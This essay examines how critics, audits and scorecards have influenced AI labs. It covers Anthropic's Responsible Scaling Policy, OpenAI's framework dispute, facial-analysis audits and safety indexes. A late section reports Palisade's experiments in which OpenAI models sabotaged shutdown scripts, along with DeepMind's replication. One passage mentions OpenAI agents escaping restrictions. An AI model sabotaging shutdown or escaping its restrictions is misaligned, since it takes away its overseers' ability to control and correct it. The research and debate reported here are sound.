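The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), with each level stricter than the last. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the crucial commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

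Later versions of Anthropic's policy loosened several requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model. The policy's change log lists all three changes, so critics could prove them without leaked information.

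A commenter on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy withdrew two objections and apologised for having read the policy too quickly on holiday. One objection was that the old policy had required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance and the new one didn't. The commenter may not have needed to withdraw that one, because Anthropic's change log describes the new approach as a replacement for "prespecified evaluations". The commenter kept the main complaint, that the "if" half of each if-then commitment had become vaguer.

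In 2025, the newsletter Obsolete wrote that Anthropic still hadn't publicly defined ASL-4, although it was treating its new model, Claude Opus 4, as ASL-3. An Anthropic employee called this false, because the company's policy listed the abilities that would require ASL-4 and the company had tested the model for them. Obsolete's article, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, makes a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. It accepts that the policy contained high-level thresholds but notes that the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised in 2023.

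On safeguards, Anthropic (2026) explained in February 2026 that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and later levels "largely undefined". The employee was right about the thresholds, but a reader who took ASL-4 to mean a set of safeguards, as the policy defined it by then, would have thought Obsolete was right.

A spokesperson also rejected Obsolete's suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying the company has a defined process for changes. The chief executive and another senior employee propose them, and the board approves them. This process makes a hasty change less likely but doesn't limit what the board can remove.

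In the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to by itself. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model have strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them.

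Critics can therefore accurately say that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as long as they mention these exceptions. Showing why the company dropped it is much harder.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it couldn't use the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, it cited a report in which RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic argues in the policy that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

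Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main purpose of the rewrite was to fix design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required defences by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something similarly drastic.

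Anthropic removed the promise not long before it might have become very expensive. A company escaping an inconvenient commitment would do this, but so would one that had looked closely at the commitment and found it unworkable. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this explanation left a lot out but didn't seem wrong (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). "Competitive pressure" could mean that Anthropic feared losing revenue or that it feared leaving the field to more reckless companies. One forum user pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to become extremely rich, which is a good reason to examine their arguments closely but doesn't show which motive decided the matter.

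People also disagree about whether Anthropic had made a promise at all. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had specifically warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He had seen few details about who promised what to whom. But he agreed that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself, and he said Anthropic was responsible for that impression. If Scanlon is right that people can take on obligations by leading others to rely on them, what employees said matters as much as the warning in the policy. Critics such as Samin have mostly quoted the policy's text,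 which is easier to check.

Before the third version of Anthropic's safety policy came out, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that the strong language in the first version was a mistake. He thinks research moves too fast for anyone to know which actions will still be wise in a few years. He also thinks firm commitments don't work, because a company that wants to escape one can rewrite it, and he gave Anthropic's earlier revisions as an example. Critics had called Google's first safety framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but Shah considered it a more honest guide to what Google would do. He was comparing his own employer with a rival, but his prediction that the commitments wouldn't hold soon proved correct.

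Wiblin, who was interviewing Karnofsky, pointed out that people who don't trust a company can't campaign for it to do whatever turns out to be right, so they ask for something specific. Karnofsky's experience suggests that a revocable commitment can still do some good. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something much like the RSP, because the policy got busy teams across the company to cooperate. The ASL-4 requirements, by contrast, seemed so far out of reach that they created little urgency, and Karnofsky felt that they put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

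None of the criticism stopped Anthropic from issuing the third version. Anthropic issued three more revisions, 3.1 to 3.3, by the end of May 2026, but the dates don't show whether critics influenced them.

### An alleged breach of California law

Once a law requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, critics can accuse a company that departs from its framework of breaking the law, not just of being inconsistent. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about complying with them. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties.

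On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said it was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but said it was being cautious.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed, according to The Decoder, accused the company of breaking the law. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards in place before the release.

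According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denied any breach and said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording by saying that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision.

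OpenAI and the Midas Project agree about the rating and the release date, so the accusation depends mainly on how to read one requirement. If high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger it, OpenAI needed the safeguards. If the model must also be highly autonomous, the answer depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was, which OpenAI is in a much better position to establish than the Midas Project. If the Midas Project misread the requirement, that would be a central error, because the alleged breach depends on that reading. But even then, OpenAI would have published a safety rule so unclear that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was following it. OpenAI also did not clarify the rule until the report that was supposed to show the model was safe to release.

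By early December 2026, the attorney general didn't appear to have announced any action over the allegation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law and is rewriting its safety rules because its agents escaped their restrictions. If the disputed requirement changes, that incident will probably have influenced the change more than the Midas Project did.

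### Which explanation fits the outcomes?

| Critique | Evidence | Error found | Company's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leaked contracts, letters and emails | None central | Partial denial, then apology | Most terms withdrawn within a week |
| Anthropic's severance terms | Private information, then a signatory's confirmation | None central | Largely confirmed | Terms removed from June 2024 |
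| Testing by the British institute | Four unnamed sources | No written promise found | Testing is hard to arrange | Access to one major model in 2026, cause unknown |
| Changes to the RSP | Published policies | Some misreadings | Defended the changes | Promise to pause not kept |
| Alleged breach of SB 53 | Published framework and risk rating | Reading disputed | Denied, but admitted ambiguity | No known penalty |

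Accuracy alone doesn't explain which criticisms changed company conduct. The two complaints about contracts were accurate, and the companies changed the contracts. The criticism that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause was just as accurate, but Anthropic did not restore the promise.

Whether critics had documents explains even less about which criticisms changed company conduct. The RSP's critics had the best documents, because Anthropic had published every version itself. Habryka had none that he could show, yet a co-founder confirmed his claim. Documents seem to matter most when a company is denying something. OpenAI had already admitted to the equity provision when Vox published the leaked papers, but the papers made it much harder to present the provision as a forgotten clause.

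Press attention can't be the whole explanation either, since the Wall Street Journal covered the new RSP and Habryka's complaint was a forum post. Staff anger is a better explanation. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI after the first story, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, the day before the company wrote to former employees. Everyone in that meeting would leave OpenAI one day and could face the same threat. The pause commitment didn't affect anyone's savings in this way, and one of Anthropic's own safety specialists had argued for a year that it should be removed.

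Legal exposure could push a company either to change its conduct or to avoid admitting fault. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", which gave OpenAI a reason to stop quickly. In the SB 53 case, conceding the point would have meant admitting to a breach of state law. A company in that position can correct its practice quietly but is unlikely to credit the critic.

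The criticisms that changed conduct differ from those that did not mainly in how much the company would have to give up. A company can easily delete a clause from a contract, but pausing development for years could ruin it. This difference doesn't explain the timing, though. OpenAI could have deleted its clause at any point after 2019, and by Kwon's account it had noticed the problem a month before Piper's story appeared. Six days after the story, it was writing to former employees that they could keep their equity.

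## Do public audits and scorecards change companies, and how do they handle mistakes?

We can't know whether OpenAI would have dropped its exit terms in May 2024 without Vox's reporting. A better test would measure several companies before and after a public criticism, and compare them with similar companies that nobody had criticised. Two audits of facial analysis software, published in 2018 and 2019, come close to this. They didn't test frontier models, so their lessons may only partly apply to AI labs. No such comparison exists for the scorecards that grade labs directly.

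### Naming three companies

Gender classification software labels photos of faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two existing test sets, so the researchers built their own from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated everyone's skin on a six-point scale, which they divided into a lighter and a darker half.

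The products labelled between 88 and 94 per cent of faces correctly overall, but their error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. So the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were good and skin tones varied widely. The gap remained, and every face that Microsoft's product got wrong there belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

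The audit's results table swaps two statistical terms. It uses "positive predictive value" (the share of faces labelled female that really are female) for the share of women whom the software labelled correctly, and vice versa. The figures are consistent only if the terms are swapped back. The error is peripheral because the percentages themselves are correct.

Joy Buolamwini later made a more visible mistake in evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) gave the error rate for lighter-skinned men as no more than 0.08 per cent, a tenth of the published figure, probably because she misplaced a decimal point. The error rate for darker-skinned women was far higher than either figure.

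On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, before the New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, while Microsoft and Megvii took a little over six months. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results along with the original ones.

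In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test, adding Amazon and a much smaller company, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
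| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and this is the biggest weakness in the comparison. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by about 19 percentage points, but to judge how much of that was due to the audit, we would need to know how much Amazon improved over the same period without it. If Amazon's error rate was 50 per cent in 2017, no better than guessing, then it also improved by about 19 points and the audit may have achieved nothing. If its error rate was 32 per cent, it barely improved, and the audit looks very effective.

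The second possibility seems more likely to me. The audit would be irrelevant only if the first were true, and few companies sell software that does no better than a coin toss. Amazon's 2018 result was also close to where IBM and Megvii had started. But I am guessing at a number that nobody recorded.

Raji and Buolamwini also didn't assign the companies at random. They picked Amazon because police used its product, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*. The audit had therefore already influenced Kairos to some extent, even though Kairos wasn't a target, which would make naming companies look less effective than it was.

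The improvements were largest for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. That is consistent with the companies responding to the audit, but this group also had the most room for improvement. Microsoft couldn't improve on lighter-skinned men because it had made no errors on them.

The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, an acknowledgement that labs rarely give their critics. The audit very probably influenced both companies, though IBM moved so fast that it may already have been working on an update. Megvii's motives are harder to judge, partly because Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language statements and American media.

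The companies had little reason to resist. Correcting the problem made their products more accurate overall, reducing total error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and none of them wanted to look worse than the other two. As with OpenAI's contracts, the companies gave up little by making the change, compared with what critics of Anthropic's pause promise were asking for.

*Saving Face* (2020) suggested that outside audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks those audits cover. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. IBM created a new problem when it tried to fix the disparities by assembling a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photos, because the people in them had never agreed to this use.

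IBM and the auditors disagreed about how much IBM's software had improved. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17 per cent for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.5 per cent on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. The higher figure is more relevant to a customer who uses every answer.

Other audits have changed products. Independent researchers and Twitter's own staff found that its automatic image-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter then stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). But successes like these are easier to remember than audits that companies ignored. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the field, found that only some audits lead to the accountability their authors want.

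### Amazon's objections

Amazon was much less receptive than IBM or Microsoft. The day after the follow-up audit made the news in January 2019, Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon Web Services, published a rebuttal titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the research misleading and objected to several details of the test.

His main complaint was that the researchers had tested the wrong task. Facial analysis estimates attributes, such as gender or whether someone is smiling. Facial recognition checks whether two photos show the same person, and police use it to look for suspects. Amazon's product, Rekognition, does both. The audit tested only gender classification, which is facial analysis, but its stated aim was to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank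 ITIF, made the same complaint about the press, arguing that virtually all coverage of the study had confused the two.

Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In her evidence to Congress, she described facial recognition as one of a wider group of facial analysis technologies.

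Wood was right that a test of gender classification can't show how often Rekognition matches a suspect to the wrong person. Calling the test "facial recognition" is a peripheral error, a loose choice of words, if the conclusion is that Amazon's software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than its competitors' software did. But if the conclusion is that Amazon's software was likely to get darker-skinned women arrested by mistake, the error is central, because the audit didn't test face matching, the step that mattered most.

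Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did test facial recognition, in 189 algorithms from across the industry. In comparisons of pairs of photos, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. So the auditors' broader worry had a sound basis. But an industry-wide result doesn't show how well Amazon's Rekognition worked, and Wood had said that outsiders couldn't download it for testing.

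Wood also objected that the researchers hadn't disclosed their confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score at which they counted the software's answer. Amazon told police to use 99 per cent. Buolamwini answered that software can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that many customers keep the default settings. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the final decisions.

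IBM's two figures show that the choice of threshold can make a big difference to gender classification results. But the 99 per cent threshold that Amazon recommended to police was for recognition, a different task that Amazon had just complained nobody had tested. The sheriff's office also showed that a company can't assume customers follow its instructions, even if a fair test of the product should follow them.

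Amazon also objected to the version of the software tested. Raji and Buolamwini ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon released what Wood called a significant set of improvements in November. By January, their figures no longer described the newest version, but they still described what Amazon had been selling. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched, because some might still be using the old version.

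Wood instead cited Amazon's own test of the newer version. It used 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy. Buolamwini replied that nobody could assess this without more information about the images. Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity, while the audits sorted them by skin tone, which varies a lot within groups such as South Asians. Amazon also hadn't published its error rates. Both sides could be right, because they had tested different versions on different people.

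Amazon reported a second test, in which it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. This is reassuring about the risk of misidentifying innocent people, but a strict threshold also makes software miss more true matches. Wood gave no figure for missed matches, so readers can't tell whether the software missed some groups more than others.

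Neither side could check the other's work. Wood said Amazon couldn't reproduce the audit and that the researchers hadn't accepted its offers to collaborate. Amazon could have settled much of the argument by publishing its test images and error rates, or by giving an independent group access to rerun both tests.

### The police moratorium

On 10 June 2020 Amazon began a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition. The audit can't be assumed to have caused the ban, because more than sixteen months had passed and much else had happened in between.

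Amazon said it hoped its one-year halt on police use of its facial recognition technology would give Congress time to pass rules, and didn't mention the audit. Pisani (2020) pointed out in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company also didn't explain why it had acted then. A police officer had killed George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May, and protests across the United States had drawn attention to how police treat Black people. The American Civil Liberties Union had been campaigning against Amazon's sales to police for two years, according to ACLU (2020).

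The protests explain the timing of Amazon's moratorium better than the company's poor results do. Microsoft and IBM had both greatly reduced the errors that *Gender Shades* found, and IBM had announced the first update within weeks. Yet in June 2020, the same month as Amazon's moratorium, IBM left the facial recognition market and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police without a federal law. If poor results had been the main reason for Amazon's decision, Microsoft should have had much less reason to do the same.

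The audits may still have contributed. Amazon shareholders had cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police. In 2019, after the follow-up audit, AI researchers made the same demand in an open letter, MIT Technology Review reported. The article described Rekognition as more likely to misidentify women and people with darker skin, so the confusion Wood had complained about persisted. That confusion doesn't seem to have weakened the campaign much.

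The campaigners also objected to uses of the technology that would be harmful even if it made no errors. Buolamwini told Congress that people can abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy", and asked for a moratorium on police use until there were proper rules. Even if Amazon had proved every one of Wood's points, it would have answered only a factual claim about Rekognition, not this objection about how such tools should be used. In May 2021 Amazon extended its own moratorium indefinitely, according to ACLU of Washington (2021).

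### Scoring what companies disclose

Raji and Buolamwini could test Amazon's software because anyone could pay to use it. Outsiders can't buy access to a lab's training data or emergency plans, so most scorecards grade what labs say about themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they enforce their rules for users. A developer gets one point for each adequate disclosure.

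In the first edition, in 2023, researchers scored the ten developers using public documents and then let them contest their scores. Meta came first with 54 points for Llama 2. BLOOMZ, an open model from the volunteer research project BigScience, got 53, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 48. BigScience had documented its training data in detail, while Meta had described Llama 2's only in general terms.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases open models, objected that autumn that some of the scores were wrong. It also argued that many of the indicators measured something other than transparency and suited commercial products better than open research projects. For example, a company can count the users of a chatbot it runs, but nobody can count the users of a model that anyone may download and run privately.

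These are two kinds of objection. A wrong mark is a factual error, which researchers can correct by checking the document again. Each one lowers a developer's score by only one point out of 100, but correcting two would have been enough to put BLOOMZ ahead of Llama 2. Whether a transparency index should include questions about users is a judgement about what transparency is for. BigScience could still think the total was unfair even if every mark it disputed were corrected.

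For the 2024 edition, developers began submitting reports on their own disclosures, which the researchers scored and the developers could contest before publication. This made the researchers much less likely to miss something a company had published. It also led to the new disclosures mentioned earlier, and the average score rose from 37 to 58.

An index like this has an advantage over most critics because a company can satisfy it by publishing a sentence. But that also makes its success easy to overrate, since a developer can gain a point for describing a weak safety test without improving the test. Scores in the third edition, in 2025, still ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that public embarrassment isn't enough to make companies open.

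### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies much more on judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so later policy changes did not count towards the grades.

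Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for plans to prevent a catastrophe from extremely capable AI, which the index calls existential safety, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

Mistakes are harder to trace in this index than in the transparency index. If a company is wrongly judged to have no policy for reporting incidents, it would lose one point in the transparency index and could ask for it back. In this index, each expert decides how much the policy matters, and the institute averages their grades. Nobody can calculate what the company's grade would have been without the mistake, and even the experts may not know.

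Averaging can also hide disagreement. The index converts letters to numbers, with 3.0 for a B, 1.7 for a C- and 0 for an F. Suppose four experts give a company a B and three give it an F. The average is 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7, or a C-, which is the same grade the company would get if all seven gave it a C-. A company deciding whether to take its grade seriously would want to know how much the experts disagreed.

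The survey reduces some errors, because companies can tell the experts about practices they haven't published. But the grades also partly reflect who takes part, since reviewers have less to give a company credit for when it doesn't answer. xAI, one of the four companies that didn't answer in 2026, dropped from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute described this as a deterioration, and xAI's conduct may well have got worse, but not answering could also have lowered its rank. The survey lets companies supply facts before the experts grade them, but doesn't by itself let them dispute the experts' conclusions.

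Meta answered the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, but this doesn't show that the index changed its behaviour. Its rank could have improved because competitors got worse, and Meta also had to prepare for new laws.

The evidence from the highest-ranked companies is discouraging. In December 2025 the index graded eight companies and gave them only Ds and Fs for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025). Seven months later the best company still had a D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". Low grades may have prevented something worse, but they didn't stop four of the best-placed companies from retreating from these commitments.

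Some of this may be because the companies reject the standard. Anthropic doesn't deny that it removed its general promise to pause, and a more accurate scorecard wouldn't address its reasons for doing so.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch was a smaller project run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised labs' evaluation reports. He listed actions he thought labs should take to prevent extreme risks, gave each a weight and scored the labs on public evidence. Readers could see which actions had earned or lost a lab points, so wrong scores were easier to find than in an average of expert grades.

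Early objections concerned Stein-Perlman's criteria. A single safety score depends on how the criteria are weighted, as does the comparison of how commercial Anthropic and OpenAI are. Publishing the weights at least lets a lab's staff see whether they disagree with him about the facts or about what matters.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the labs on the scorecard, said he believed some of its conclusions, which he said was usually not true of other scorecards. But he doubted it was useful yet. This is only one employee's opinion, and it doesn't specify which conclusions he believed. Still, it shows that a safety researcher inside a lab can find a critique believable without finding it useful. Staff can see from a score that their lab is weak on security, which they probably already know, but the score may not help them choose what to fix first.

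Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. A scorecard that nobody updates accumulates factual errors, even if every score was right when he entered it. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause five months after he stopped, so any credit an old scorecard gives the company for that commitment is now a mistake.

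## What happens when lab researchers dispute an outsider's technical finding?

When an outsider publishes an experiment on an AI model, a lab's researchers can run it again, changing one condition at a time to see when the result disappears. They can then say exactly where an error lies, and often repair it, without discussing anyone's motives. By contrast, no test could settle the continuing disagreement about what Anthropic promised its early investors. Four technical disputes from 2025 left published experiments and written replies, which are good evidence of who was right but weak evidence of what the labs changed afterwards.

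### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), its researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave AI models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer was about to shut down. A model could allow the shutdown, or sabotage the shutdown script and keep working.

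OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told each model to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still disobeyed some of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every test. Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Palisade wrote clearer instructions, but even when told to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented it in 47 per cent of tests.

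Rohin Shah suggested that Google DeepMind's interpretability team look into Palisade's result, and *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes what the team found. Palisade hadn't shared its code yet, so the team rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
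| Instructions say a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

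These percentages aren't comparable with Palisade's because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem, such as trying to save the answers first. By this stricter measure, the lab's own researchers reported that Gemini failed to comply 16 per cent of the time after an explicit warning, although Palisade had recorded no sabotage by Gemini in a similar condition.

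Google DeepMind concluded that the models resisted because their instructions were unclear about which task came first. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In the condition with an explicit warning, 89 per cent of the runs in which it didn't comply included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One researcher compared the test to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, most players will assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

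The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they accepted that a model which misreads its instructions could cause serious accidents. Compliance in all 1,000 runs also doesn't prove that the model would always comply. A model that sabotaged 0.3 per cent of shutdowns would still have about a 5 per cent chance of complying in all 1,000 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Palisade's side replied that they and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, agreed on the main point, that the models resisted largely to finish their task. They said Palisade had never blamed a general drive to survive, which is mostly fair. The original post did say that models sometimes showed "survival-oriented behavior", because they resisted more after a warning that they would never run again. But it offered survival as one of several hypotheses, and said the models had probably recognised that warning as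 fiction.

The ambiguous instructions in Palisade's experiment are a central error if someone concludes from the experiment that AI models want to live. They are peripheral to the narrower conclusion that some models disabled a shutdown script after being told to leave it alone, because the models did do that.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts but kept arguing about what they meant. One commenter thought Google DeepMind had missed the point. Safety researchers have long predicted that a system with almost any goal will resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The commenter argued that a model that disables a script to finish its maths is doing this, and that a clearer instruction fixes only one instance of the problem. A Google DeepMind researcher answered that a goal users can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one that a model carries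 from task to task. Running the test again can't settle this, because they disagree about which behaviour to worry about.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

According to Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei referred to the finding in a New York Times article. Representative Scott Perry told a House hearing that the AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. He did not mention that the experimenters had given o3 the goal it protected, which was to finish a set of maths problems.

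### Puzzles that nobody could solve

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, criticised claims about what AI models can do, not how any lab handles safety. It is still a useful comparison because critics found an error in it that anyone can verify.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. They made each puzzle gradually bigger. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. They suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

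In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's boat held three people when there were four or more pairs. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out that this puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had therefore scored models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. A computer can check the six-pair version quickly, because twelve people and a boat on two banks allow at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements.

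Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, was weaker. The player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens (word fragments) to write each move. Twelve disks would then take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit Apple gave most of its models, but thirteen would take about 82,000, so failure at thirteen disks shows nothing about reasoning.

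But the models started failing at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. Lawsen suggested that they were choosing to stop early, and quoted a model that had cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". Apple had a good answer, which was that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move so early.

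Small slips might explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of writing all 2,550 tokens of an eight-disk solution correctly, compared with 77 per cent if it gets each token right 99.99 per cent of the time. Apple reran the model DeepSeek-R1 with random variation turned off, and it still failed at eight disks. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have had a small, consistent tendency to slip. Other results fit that explanation. Lawsen found in a few trials that several models could write a program that solved the puzzle for fifteen disks. Yet when Apple gave models the method and asked them to carry it out themselves, they failed at about the same number of disks as before.

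Apple revised its paper to limit River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, remove Tower of Hanoi results above twelve disks and add a section answering critics. It kept its main conclusion, because models had mostly begun to fail River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only eleven moves. The impossible puzzles therefore mattered a great deal to any claim about six pairs, but little to the claim that accuracy collapses. Apple didn't quite admit the mistake. The revised paper calls the larger puzzles "less suitable" for testing planning, but doesn't say that they have no solution or credit Lawsen.

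Lawsen's reply also had errors. An early version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which made the token limit look much more restrictive than it was. It also gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formulas. Lawsen had intended the paper as "obvious satire", as quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Gary Marcus, who defended Apple, called it "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Marcus was right about the errors, but the reply was also right that six pairs can't cross the river, and Apple's researchers evidently noticed that point despite the errors.

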